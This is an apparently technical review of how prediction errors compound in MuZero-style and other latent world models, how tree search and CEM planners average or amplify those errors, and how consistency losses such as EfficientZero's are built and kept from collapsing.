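The units of the value errors differ between games. In the board games a value lies between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win, so a squared error of 0.1 in Go means the prediction is off by about 0.3. In Ms. Pacman the worst errors are about 1,000 points, for an agent that scores about 4,500 per game. The comparison is with f's own output on the encoded state, so the column measures how much unrolling changes the model's prediction and leaves out any error f makes on real observations.

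Errors were generally larger on games from the start of training, which the final model is no longer trained on much. In Go the picture error rose about tenfold. In both board games the latent, policy and value errors rose and fell from move to move and were higher for the second player's moves. Pong had regular spikes in the reward and value errors because the predicted points were mistimed. A model that predicts the right point one step late makes two reward errors, although the mistake hardly matters for planning.

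Guei and colleagues attribute the difference between board games and Atari to the complexity of the images. The rules may also matter. A move in Gomoku adds one stone and leaves the rest of the board unchanged, and g receives that move as input, so the next position follows almost directly. In Breakout, the next frame depends on the exact position, speed and angle of a ball that this model's decoder could not reconstruct.

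### Why the errors level off

In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors stopped growing after about 100 steps. Guei and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may keep errors from growing without limit. But the errors may have leveled off only after the predictions became useless, as in many of Lambert and colleagues' simulations.

*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a way to distinguish the two, using a latent model that is not MuZero-style. It divides the distance between unrolled and encoded states by the average distance between the encodings of unrelated states, so a value of 1 means that the prediction is no closer to the truth than a state picked at random. The curves levelled off near 1, so the plateau in that experiment meant that the predictions had lost their information about the true state.

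Nobody has published this ratio for the Atari models. Their whole-game trajectories had separated from the real ones, so loss of information is the more likely explanation in those two games. The Go and Gomoku trajectories stayed aligned with the real ones, so the errors there do seem to have stayed small.

In the whole-game curves, unroll depth equals the time since the game began, so an error that falls as the game goes on may only mean that late positions are easier to predict. The latent error in Go and the policy error in Breakout did fall at times. The five-step curve is a useful control for this because its depth stays the same throughout the game.

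### The consistency loss was on in the Atari models

Guei and colleagues gave the consistency loss a weight of 1 in the three Atari models and 0 in the two board-game models. The Atari models lost track of the game when unrolled beyond five steps, while the board-game models stayed aligned for whole games. This difference in training affects how the contrast between board games and Atari should be interpreted, since the models that drifted were trained with the loss.

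This is not evidence that the consistency loss does harm, because the games are different and the decoder's loss had a weight of 25 in Atari and 1 in the board games. A fair test would unroll two Breakout models, identical except for the consistency loss, to the same depths. The group trained Breakout models with and without it, but compared only their scores and the pictures decoded at depth 0.

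The result rules out the strongest version of the claim, that a five-step consistency loss is enough to keep predictions accurate at any depth. The loss compares unrolled and encoded states only at depths 1 to 5, and the Atari trajectories stayed aligned at depth 5.

### Three measurements that can disagree

A blurred picture, a distance in latent space and a wrong value are different errors, and any one or two of them can occur without the rest.

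A blurry decoded picture can mean either that the latent state has lost the information or that the decoder never learned to extract it. Guei and colleagues got clearer pictures than earlier work on Atari and thought this might be because they gave the decoder's loss much more weight.

The average over pixels also gives little weight to small objects. In Breakout, the ball is the most important object on the screen for the player, but it covers only about 2 of the 9,216 pixels in the resized frame. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, removing the ball adds at most about 0.0002 to the mean squared error, while the errors in the table go up to about 0.03. Pong has the lowest picture error of the five games, below Go's, probably because most of its screen never changes.

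Latent distance can overstate how much a model's predictions degrade, because value equivalence doesn't require unrolled states to match encoded ones. In Go, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.57, and it was nearly the same for five-step and whole-game unrolls, yet the decoded boards followed the real game.

*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* compares two models and shows that latent drift is only loosely connected to the error in decoded predictions. Both models' latent states drifted from the encoded ones by fairly similar amounts, but the first model's decoded predictions crossed the error threshold after 3.87 time units and the second's after 6.97. The second model also trained its decoder on unrolled states, so some of its gain may come from a decoder that works better on drifted states.

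The value error is closest to what the search uses, but it can also miss mistakes. A reward predicted too high at one step can offset one predicted too low at the next. A small average error over the agent's usual actions also doesn't mean the error is small for unusual ones, as the tests on unlikely sequences showed.

In Gomoku, the decoded boards in MuZero's search tree were blurred for positions past the end of the game, but the predicted values could still be accurate. In one tree, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the model's value for Black stayed at 0.995. Guei and colleagues then unrolled 500 finished games for another 100 steps each and compared the predicted values with the real results. The values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end and became badly wrong after that.

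## How search reduces or magnifies the effect of model error

MuZero plays many games at a superhuman level even though its predictions get worse with depth. One reason is that its search averages many predicted values before it chooses a move. Another is that its policy prior keeps the search close to actions the model has learned about. A planner without these safeguards can magnify model error by choosing actions whose results its model overrates.

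### Averaging many values

Each Q value is an average over simulations, which reduces random errors in the individual estimates but not errors they all share. If 100 independent estimates are each off by about 0.3, some too high and some too low, their mean is off by about 0.03, but if all 100 are 0.3 too high, their mean is also 0.3 too high.

To find out which case applies to MuZero, Guei and colleagues averaged values over N consecutive positions of a game in two ways. One average used the values that f gives for the encoded states. The other used its values for states unrolled from the position just before them:

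(1/N) Σ_(n=1..N) v_(t+n−1)^0  and  (1/N) Σ_(n=1..N) v_(t−1)^n

They call the gap between the two the N-step mean value error. A larger N stands for a larger search tree, whose average includes deeper states. They used N = 1, 15 and 30, which match the average tree depths reached with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations in Go and Gomoku, and with 1, 50 and more than 400 in Pong.

In Go, the error was much lower with N = 15 or 30 than with N = 1, even though the longer averages include deeper and less accurate states. Guei and colleagues think the unrolled values fluctuate around the right ones, so the errors cancel. The result in Gomoku was similar, and the error levelled off at around 0.2. The curves for 15 and 30 were almost identical because a Gomoku game lasts only 30 to 40 moves, so most averages reached the end of the game before they had used N positions. In Pong, N made no real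 difference because the values, though within a limited distance of the right ones, were consistently too high or too low, and averaging could not correct that.

This test is milder than a real search because it follows the moves of recorded games. A search tree also averages over moves the agent would rarely play, and He and colleagues found larger errors for those moves. The N = 1 curve is also hard to interpret. By the formula, it uses states only one step deep, yet Guei and colleagues attribute its rise during a Go game to longer unrolling.

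Guei and colleagues then connect the result to the theory of UCT, the older search rule from which MuZero's PUCT formula descends. UCT treats the actions at a node like slot machines with unknown average payouts, and its chance of picking a suboptimal action provably goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. Suppose a simulation through action i returns the true value μ_i plus an error δ. The mean over many simulations is then μ_i + Δ_i, where Δ_i is the average of the errors. They assume that single errors δ tend to grow with depth and that Δ_i tends to shrink as more values are averaged. If Δ_i goes to zero for every action, the proof still applies, and the search finds the best action despite the bad predictions.

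The condition on Δ_i is the argument's weak point because it requires errors to average to zero, and Pong's don't. The two assumptions also come from the plots for Go and Gomoku, so the argument shows what follows if errors cancel but doesn't explain why they should. They may not cancel in a tree, because every node below an inaccurate latent state inherits that state's error, and more simulations in the same branch may repeat the mistake. The guarantee is also for an unlimited number of simulations, while MuZero uses 50 or 800.

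A constant bias doesn't have to hurt play, though, because the search only needs to rank the actions. If every value in the tree is 0.3 too high, the ranking stays the same. MuZero removes such a shift by rescaling Q between the smallest and largest values in the tree. Harm comes from errors that differ between actions, and the N-step mean value error can't distinguish these from a shared bias.

### Playing with more simulations

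If averaging is enough to cancel the errors, a model should play at least as well with a larger search as with a smaller one. Guei and colleagues tested their five trained models with different numbers of simulations per move and expressed performance as a percentage of that at 400 simulations. Training had used only 16 simulations in the board games and 18 in Atari.

Guei and colleagues found that more simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku across the range they tested. In Pong, the number of simulations made no difference, since the agent reached the best possible score anyway. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The researchers suggest that accumulated value errors eventually harmed the search.

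This fits the measurements at depth, where the board-game models stayed close to the real game and the Breakout and Ms. Pacman models diverged from it. A search with thousands of simulations also goes far beyond the training unroll length of 5, since the average depth in Pong was already about 30 with a little over 400 simulations. But they didn't repeat the test with a perfect simulator in place of g, so the value network's errors on unfamiliar positions could also explain the drop. Both models that got worse used the consistency loss, so it did not prevent the decline, although it may have delayed it.

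A larger tree also contains more positions that cannot occur. In Gomoku, the share of nodes past the end of the game rose as the tree grew and as the game neared its end. These nodes probably do little damage, because the predicted values stay accurate for a while past the end.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Ms. Pacman with different numbers of simulations per move. The agent learned a good policy with only 6, fewer than the number of actions, and more simulations raised its score significantly. When they replaced MuZero's objective with a model-free one and removed the search, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

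### How the policy prior protects the search

The prior determines which model errors can affect the search. Suppose one action at a node has a prior of 0.9 and has received every visit so far, while another has a prior of 0.01 and a Q value that is 0.1 lower. Under the PUCT formula, the second action gets its first visit only after about 200 simulations have passed through the node, so a search with 50 simulations never tries it. If all 18 Atari actions had the same prior, the second action would get its first visit after about four simulations. Because g gets little training on actions the agent rarely takes, a search that follows the prior avoids many of the model's worst predictions.

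He and colleagues tested this by running the search with the policy prior and with the same prior for every action, a version they call free search. They ran each version with the learned model and with the real environment as a perfect model, and compared all four combinations with an agent that samples its moves from the policy prior without searching. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value network from the search and estimated the value of a new node by playing random actions inside the model. They capped the planning horizon at 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

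Free search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked after some training, but it needed more simulations than free search in the real environment and never performed as well.

Adding the prior helped the search. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, search guided by the prior beat the prior alone if it had enough simulations, but by much less than the same search did in the real environment. In Breakout, more simulations improved the search, but it never beat the prior alone.

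The prior also speeds up search in a perfect model, because it saves simulations that would go to bad moves. If this were its only benefit, the gap between search with and without the prior should be about the same for the learned and perfect models, and should close as the number of simulations grows. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though not in Breakout, He et al. found that the gap was larger for the learned model and did not close quickly.

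To check the explanation, they measured the value prediction error on the action sequences that the search tried in Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps. The error was smaller when the prior guided the search, and the visits stayed closer to the prior's probabilities. The prior therefore acts as a crude guard against model error, though it wasn't designed as one. But it also keeps the agent from discovering a better policy that differs a lot from its current one.

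These conditions are harsher than MuZero's normal ones. The Lunar Lander model was trained on ten-step sequences of the agent's own play, so 128 random actions take it far outside its training. With the ordinary search, which includes the value network, the same agents did much better than the policy prior alone throughout training in all three tasks. Some of that gain may come from the value network rather than the model.

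### How little deep search adds at test time

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) examines where search matters in MuZero. It compares agents that use search for different purposes on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, the small maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9x9 Go, and three simulated control tasks. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100 per cent.

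| What the agent uses deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one-step lookahead for training targets only) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it produces better targets and more useful experience. Search at test time made a big difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum.

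Training didn't need deep search either. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. The limit made little difference in most tasks, and a depth of 2 gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deep trees helped in Ms. Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go, and hurt in Minipacman. Model errors at depth 20 can't matter much in tasks where two steps of lookahead are enough.

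Hamrick and colleagues then gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, compared with 10 to 50 in normal use. This test left out Go. Normal MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the same agent without search, but with 625 simulations the median score was 4.7 points below normal. Scores improved slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban, fell on Minipacman, and showed no overall trend on the other tasks. The researchers consider compounding model error a possible cause of the drop.

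The most informative test of model error replaced MuZero's learned model with the real simulator at test time. With 25, 125 or 625 simulations, the median gain over normal MuZero was only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was the exception, since its score more than doubled at 625 simulations. But the simulator also contains information that the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so a better learned model might not match that gain. In the other tasks, even a perfect model would have added little at test time, so a consistency loss could gain little there by making test-time unrolls more accurate. It could still help during training, where search matters most.

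He and colleagues found that a perfect model helped much more in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The two results are compatible because He and colleagues removed the value network and relied on the model for the whole return. Model error does the most harm when the search has to work out what the policy and value networks haven't already learned.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the prior. Scores collapsed with any amount of search, even in the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, an agent with a budget of five simulations tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. It did much worse than an agent that followed the prior without searching. The simulator made no mistakes, so the errors must have come from the value network, which is unreliable in positions that follow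 unlikely actions. Search guided by the prior hides these errors too, because it rarely visits those positions.

The last test used new Minipacman mazes, after training on 5, 10 or 100 others. With the learned model, search improved performance slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. With the real simulator, performance did not drop until 3,125 simulations. Model errors therefore explain part of the drop, but even with a perfect model, errors in the values and the prior reduced performance when the search was long enough.

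### Planners that seek out the model's mistakes

A planner that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to pick an overestimate. If 300 plans are equally good and the model's error on each is random, the plan that looks best will look better than it is by nearly three standard deviations of the error. Averaging cannot correct this if the planner scores each plan once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If it then searches near those plans, it moves towards the plans that the model overestimates most.

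Several 2026 studies measured this in goal-reaching latent planners, including DINO-WM, LeWorldModel (LeWM) and JEPA-WM. These planners have no rewards and usually no policy or value network. They score an action sequence by the distance between its predicted final state and the encoding of a goal image. Most of them search for a sequence that minimizes this distance with the cross-entropy method (CEM). For example, CEM samples 300 random sequences, keeps the 30 with the smallest predicted distance, samples 300 new ones around those, and repeats this 30 times. The agent then carries out the average of the last 30 sequences it kept.

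Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, show one such search on PushT. An expert's action sequence had a predicted cost of 4.75. CEM lowered the predicted cost to 4.40, but its actions moved steadily away from the expert's, and its largest action was 2.32 times as large as the expert's largest. Pham and Bera call this single example representative. It doesn't by itself show that the plan failed.

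Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, carried out the plan that CEM had after every iteration, starting each time from the same position. On three tasks, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 during the search, but the success rate peaked early and then declined. In Wall and TwoRoom, the agent must get through a door between two rooms, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The last column gives the share of problems that the plan from some earlier iteration solved but the plan after 30 iterations did not.

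| Task | Best iteration | After 30 | After 60 | Solved, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 52% |
| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 7% |

Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. The predicted cost did not reveal these failures, because it was about equally low for failing and successful plans. Among 50 plans from the same iteration on Wall, about 85 per cent of a predicted cost difference between two plans was real at iteration 10, but only 44 per cent was at iteration 20, so by then the search was choosing mostly on model error.

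On Wall, a flaw in the training data caused most of the failures. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates and predicted only half of the agent's real change in position, so CEM chose actions that were too large. After retraining on corrected positions, the share of lost problems fell from 52 to 5 per cent and success rose from 0.39 to 0.82. The original model's prediction error on validation data was normal, so its average accuracy did not reveal the flaw. More search does not cancel errors like this one because they are all in the same direction.

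Pham and Bera's planner, LEAP, improves a few starting plans with gradients instead of sampling thousands. A small network trained on expert data proposes the starting plan. LEAP also adds a term to the planning objective for the physical state decoded from the predicted latent state, and clips the final actions to the allowed range. With the same frozen LeWM model, LEAP succeeded in 94.8 per cent of trials on four tasks, against 77.5 per cent for CEM.

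In a smaller test with 50 trials per task, LEAP reached 96.5 per cent, LEAP without the extra cost term reached 91.0, and CEM reached 77.0. About 14 of LEAP's 19.5-point gain over CEM therefore came from the rest of the planner, since the model and the goal cost stayed the same. The proposal network plays much the same role as MuZero's policy prior, because it starts the search near actions in the training data. But Pham and Bera changed the optimiser, the number of candidates and the clipping together, so their results don't show how much the proposal network contributed.

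### Low prediction error and poor choices

A more accurate model may not choose better actions. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the prediction error into two parts to show why. From one starting position they took J = 300 action sequences, each with a predicted final latent state x_j and the encoding y_j of the state it really reached. With x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all sequences, the mean squared error is exactly

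(1/J) Σ_j ‖x_j − y_j‖² = ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² + (1/J) Σ_j ‖(x_j − x̄) − (y_j − ȳ)‖²

The first term on the right is an error that all the actions share. The second measures mistakes about how the actions differ, and a planner needs those differences to choose between them.

One study used the real outcomes to correct either the prediction error shared across actions or the error in the differences between actions, then checked which correction led to better choices. It tested four kinds of latent model (PLDM, PreJEPA, DINO-WM and DreamerV3) on four tasks, with 256 starting positions per task. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences between actions led to better choices, even though it left more total error. The ranking of plans matched their real physical results more closely, and the 30 top-ranked plans had better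 real results. No combination clearly favoured correcting the shared error on either measure.

However, in a separate test on LeWM that executed the average of the selected plans, correcting the shared error worked better on PushT and on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. A shared error can change the ranking of plans when the cost is a squared distance to a goal, because the shift moves some predictions closer to the goal than others. Which part of the error matters more therefore depends on the setting and can't be determined from the size of the total error.

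They also ranked LeWM's plans by the encodings of the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones. The correlation with the true physical ranking rose from 0.193 to 0.631 on PushT and from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher, so prediction error caused much of the bad ranking on these tasks. On Cube, the correlation was near zero either way for all five models they tried, so even perfect predictions would not have helped.

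Training on squared error can also make a model worse at telling actions apart. When Min and colleagues continued training LeWM's predictor on PushT, the predicted differences between actions shrank from 0.71 to 0.25 of their real size at 20 model steps. If a model often gets the direction of a difference wrong, predicting a small difference gives a lower squared error than predicting a large one. In an extreme case, they removed the term that keeps LeWM's encoder from collapsing, and the error over five model steps fell by four orders of magnitude while success fell on every task.

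Better predicted differences did not reliably lead to better play, however. The experiments covered six versions of the loss on four tasks with three random seeds (72 runs), and the most relevant ones were tested with the full planner. One version improved the predicted differences on Reacher by 8.4 per cent, but its success rate was 2.3 points lower than that of the ordinary loss, and the margin of error for that gap included zero. None of the new losses improved success by a statistically clear amount on any task.

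Like the standard loss of these models, a consistency loss compares one predicted state with one encoded state for each recorded step. The comparison does not include the state a different action would have led to from the same position, so the loss cannot give more weight to the differences between actions' outcomes than to what those outcomes have in common.

Planning sometimes fails because of the cost function rather than model error. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) tested a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom. The planner looked at most 25 environment steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the model's prediction error was only 0.189 times the error of assuming that nothing changes. But the squared latent distance to the goal, which served as the cost, had a correlation of only 0.426 with the real distance. It stopped rising at a real distance of about 80 units and fell beyond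 about 120, so a plan could lower its cost by moving away from the goal. Singh also trained a replacement cost on the number of frames between two images. It measured real distance less accurately than a probe trained to read positions, but it led to better plans because it assigned a higher cost to crossing the wall between the rooms.

### Evidence that more search helps

Model error is not always the main cause of failure in these planners. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran candidate plans from JEPA-WM and DINO-WM in the simulator. With a small search on PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a goal in a maze, JEPA-WM's final candidates included a successful plan in 90.3 per cent of episodes, but the best-scoring one succeeded in only 56.2 per cent. A larger search still helped on PushT, where the success rate of a single JEPA-WM plan rose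 from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent when the search grew from 320 to 9,000 sequences.

After the larger search, the best-scoring candidate did no better than a randomly chosen one from the final round. The score had helped move the whole group towards good plans, but it could not distinguish better plans from worse ones within the group. Replanning every few actions raised success on PointMaze from 77.1 to 91.0 per cent, because each new observation corrects the model's state.

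Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute at least 55 per cent of the reported failures to the search in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*. Their models predict five actions at a time, but standard CEM samples those five independently, so the random choices largely cancel within each block and the search explores only small movements. When they instead sampled one action per block and repeated it five times, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes over three tasks, with the same models, costs and number of sequences.

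This is consistent with the evidence that planners exploit model errors, because Yin and colleagues count such exploitation as a search failure. They define a search failure as any failure that another planner could have avoided with the same model and budget. In a further test, they used a planner that carries out a single sampled plan rather than an average. With this planner, the repeated actions worsened performance on PushT, and 35.4 per cent of the five-step movements left the range of the training data, compared with 0.7 per cent under CEM.

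### How these planners differ from MuZero

Several differences make MuZero less exposed to this problem. Its search uses a policy prior, tries far fewer action sequences, and averages the values of many positions before comparing actions. CEM averages the actions of the highest-scoring plans, after the model's errors have already affected which plans score highest. MuZero also replans after every move, whereas many of these planners carry out 25 environment steps before replanning.

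The models also learn from different data. The goal-reaching models learn from a fixed set of recordings and stay frozen during planning. If MuZero's search overrates a move during training, the agent may play it, see the poor result and train on it. This should remove some of the errors that the search would otherwise exploit, but only where the agent keeps playing and has enough experience.

MuZero's model also learns to predict the rewards and values that the search adds up, so it does not rely on a distance between latent states, which may have little to do with the task. Its training can still miss errors on untried actions. When He and colleagues removed the prior and the value network, MuZero's search was much more like these planners and failed outright in two of the three tasks.

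## How a consistency loss is built and what it constrains

MuZero trains its dynamics network, g, only on rewards, values and policies. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, argue that this is too little when an agent has only two hours of play to learn from. The reward is one number per step, and in many games it is almost always zero. The value target contains the agent's own noisy estimates, and the policy target comes from a search that uses the half-trained model. The replay buffer also holds the next observation, which their agent, EfficientZero, encodes as a latent state of 6 × 6 × 64 = 2,304 numbers. Penalising the mismatch between this state and the one g predicts gives g much more to learn from than a single reward.

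This argument is about the amount of training signal, not compounding error. EfficientZero addresses compounding error with another component, the value prefix, a network that predicts the sum of the rewards along a path instead of each reward in turn. The 2026 survey *World Models* does list the consistency loss among the remedies for compounding error, along with short rollouts and models that predict at several time scales, but it concludes that no current approach fully resolves the conflict between planning further ahead and relying more heavily on a faulty model. A richer signal could reduce the one-step error e without changing the amplification factor L, so it matters exactly what the loss penalises.

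### One update

EfficientZero's training update begins like MuZero's and then adds a comparison:

1. From a recorded position t, the encoder computes z_t^0, and g unrolls it along the five actions the agent really took. This gives z_t^1 to z_t^5.
2. The encoder also processes the five observations that followed, which gives the encoded states z_(t+1)^0 to z_(t+5)^0. MuZero's basic update skips this step.
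3. A small network called the projector, P1, converts each of these ten states into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Another small network, the predictor P2, then transforms the five vectors that came from unrolled states.
4. At each depth, the update measures the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss is the negative of this number, so its minimum is −1.
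5. The optimiser treats the vectors from the encoded states as constants. This is the stop-gradient. It can reduce the loss by moving the prediction towards the target, but it gets no signal to move the target towards the prediction.
6. The consistency loss joins the reward, policy and value losses with a weight of 2, compared with 1 for the policy and 0.25 for the value. One gradient step then changes h, g, f, P1 and P2 together.

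Ye and colleagues chose the encoded state as the target because it comes from the observation and probably describes that moment more accurately. Before encoding, they shift each image by up to four pixels and vary its intensity, so the encoder learns to ignore such changes. The search applies g and f directly to the latent states and never uses P1 or P2.

The stop-gradient covers only the target side. As with MuZero's other losses, the gradient still passes back through the dynamics function g into the encoder, so the loss also trains the encoder to produce starting states that are easier to unroll.

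Because g receives its own outputs from the second step onward, the loss covers accumulated error as well as one-step error. Some latent planners are instead trained with teacher forcing, where the model always starts from an encoded observation, but during planning the model has to work from its own predictions. *CARE-WM* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between training and planning, and cites supervision at several rollout depths as an existing remedy. EfficientZero's loss provides such supervision at depths 1 to 5.

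### Five versions of the formula

EfficientZero's loss is similar to an earlier one that Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) added to a model-free agent in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*. The resulting agent, SPR, learns a dynamics network only to improve its encoder and never plans with it. Schwarzer and colleagues suggested trying such a loss on a MuZero-style model, which EfficientZero then did.

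De Vries and colleagues added a plain squared-distance loss to MuZero. They called it "contrastive" regularisation, but unlike most contrastive losses, it has no term that pushes the latent states of different situations apart.

Two other versions come from simulated robot control. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) presents TD-MPC, a planner that samples action sequences and scores each by its predicted rewards over a few steps plus a predicted value at the end. *Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents TCRL, which removes much of that design and trains the encoder and the dynamics network only on reward prediction and consistency.

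The table gives each loss at unroll depth k in this report's notation. Here sg marks a stop-gradient, and h_m and P1_m are slowly changing copies of the encoder and projector.

| Agent | Consistency loss at depth k |
|---|---|
| MuZero with squared distance | ‖z_t^k − sg(z_(t+k)^0)‖² |
| SPR | −cos( P2(P1(z_t^k)), P1_m(h_m(o_(t+k))) ) |
| EfficientZero | −cos( P2(P1(z_t^k)), sg(P1(z_(t+k)^0)) ) |
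| TD-MPC | λ^(k−1) · ‖z_t^k − h_m(o_(t+k))‖² |
| TCRL | −γ^k · cos( z_t^k, h_m(o_(t+k)) ) |

The slow copy is called a momentum encoder. After every update, its weights θ_m move a little towards the weights θ of the main encoder:

θ_m ← τ θ_m + (1 − τ) θ

With τ = 0.99, the old weights lose half their influence after about 69 updates. With τ = 0, the copy has the same weights as the main encoder, and the only difference is the stop-gradient. SPR uses τ = 0.99 without image augmentation and τ = 0 with it, so its loss with augmentation is nearly the same as EfficientZero's.

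These designs are still in use. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends EfficientZero to continuous actions and keeps its formula. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses SPR's version, also with five steps, for agents that learn from a stream of experience.

Squared distance depends on both the length and the direction of the vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) match perfectly. If both vectors have length 1, the two measures agree, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2cos. A cosine of 0.99 between such vectors still leaves an angle of about 8 degrees and a distance of 0.14.

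The losses also weight depths differently. SPR and EfficientZero weight every depth equally, while TD-MPC reduces the weight by a factor of λ at each further step. If λ were 0.5, the fifth step would count one-sixteenth as much as the first. This weighting makes sense when distant predictions are unreliable, but it constrains the model least at the depths where accumulated error is largest.

### Collapse and what prevents it

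A consistency loss has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder maps every observation to the same vector and g always returns that vector. Every prediction is then exactly right, but the latent state contains no information. A squared-distance loss also allows a milder form of collapse, because multiplying all latent states by 0.1 makes the loss 100 times smaller without improving any prediction.

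A one-dimensional example shows how training can drift in that direction, and what the stop-gradient changes. Suppose an observation is a number o, and the next one is ρo plus some noise that nobody can predict. The encoder multiplies an observation by w, and g multiplies a latent state by b. The squared distance is then, on average,

w² · ( (b − ρ)² · E[o²] + σ² )

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Without a stop-gradient, the optimiser can always lower this number by shrinking w, even if b equals ρ and the model is as good as it can be. The noise term keeps the pressure on until w reaches zero. With a stop-gradient on the target, the slope of the loss with respect to w becomes

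2 · b · w · (b − ρ) · E[o²]

The slope no longer contains the noise term and is zero when b = ρ, so the loss does not push the encoder to shrink once the model is correct. The stop-gradient removes the constant pull towards collapse. But the slope is also zero at w = 0, so collapse is still a solution, and an encoder that reached it would stay there.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the protections in SPR one at a time on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 Atari games with about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 1. SPR had a median of 0.415. When the targets came from the main encoder without a stop-gradient, the median fell to 0.278, below the 0.346 that the same agent reached with no consistency loss. Replacing the cosine with a squared distance lowered the median to 0.040, barely better than random play, which they attribute to collapse.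 They point to DeepMDP, a 2019 method with a squared distance and no separate target encoder, whose developers also ran into collapse and added a loss for reconstructing the observations to prevent it.

However, TD-MPC uses a squared distance and learns hard tasks, such as making a simulated dog walk. One reason may be that TD-MPC, like MuZero, also trains its encoder on rewards and values. A collapsed encoder would give every situation the same predicted value, which those losses penalise. Zhao and colleagues found that learning the value function jointly stabilised training with the squared distance. Without a value function, the squared distance still worked on most of their tasks, but training on Dog Walk became unstable, although the encoder didn't collapse.

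MuZero rescales its latent states, which stops the encoder from lowering the loss by shrinking the whole state. The encoder could still map every observation to the same rescaled vector. SPR also rescales its latent states, but it computes its loss on projected vectors, which the projector can shrink. This might be why the squared distance failed in SPR.

Shrinking the latent states can't lower a cosine loss, but the loss doesn't limit their growth either. When Zhao and colleagues used it in joint training with the value function, the largest entries of the latent states kept growing and performance got worse. When they used squared distance instead, the consistency loss came to dominate the total loss on Dog Run, which also hurt performance. They avoided both problems by training the value function separately, but a MuZero-style agent can't do this if its model is to learn from values.

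The projector, predictor and stop-gradient come from BYOL and SimSiam, two methods for learning image features without labels. Both take two altered copies of one image and train the network to predict its output for one copy from its output for the other. BYOL computes the target with a momentum encoder, while SimSiam uses the current encoder with a stop-gradient. EfficientZero follows SimSiam but replaces the two copies with two latent states for the same moment, one unrolled from the past and one encoded from the observation. Ye and colleagues added g between the two branches because SimSiam treats images in isolation, which could give consecutive frames very different encodings.

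Nobody has fully explained why SPR works with τ = 0. Schwarzer and colleagues note that BYOL learned very poor features in that case, and they suspect that SPR's reinforcement learning loss discourages collapse. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because SimSiam also uses the current encoder to compute its targets and learns useful features without rewards.

The reward, value and policy losses keep situations apart only if the situations differ in reward, value or policy. Two positions with the same value and the same best move can share a latent state even if they lead to different futures. The losses also separate situations least well in games with rare rewards, where Ye and colleagues consider the consistency loss most necessary, because the correct value looks the same almost everywhere until the agent has found some reward.

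### What the projector lets through

EfficientZero's consistency loss compares projected vectors, but its search uses the latent states themselves, so the loss can miss errors that affect the search. Suppose latent states have two entries, the projector keeps only the first, and the predictor leaves its input unchanged. If the unrolled state is (1, 0) and the encoded state of the same moment is (1, 1), both projections are 1 and the loss is at its minimum. But if f returns five times the second entry as the value, it gives 0 for the unrolled state and 5 for the encoded one, so a search that reaches this node would use the wrong value.

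A direct comparison would catch this. The squared distance between the two states is 1, and their cosine is 0.71.

EfficientZero's projector must lose some information because it passes 2,304 numbers through hidden layers of 512 units. As a result, many different latent states have the same projection. The value loss limits the harm, since in the example it would push f(1, 0) and f(1, 1) towards the same target.

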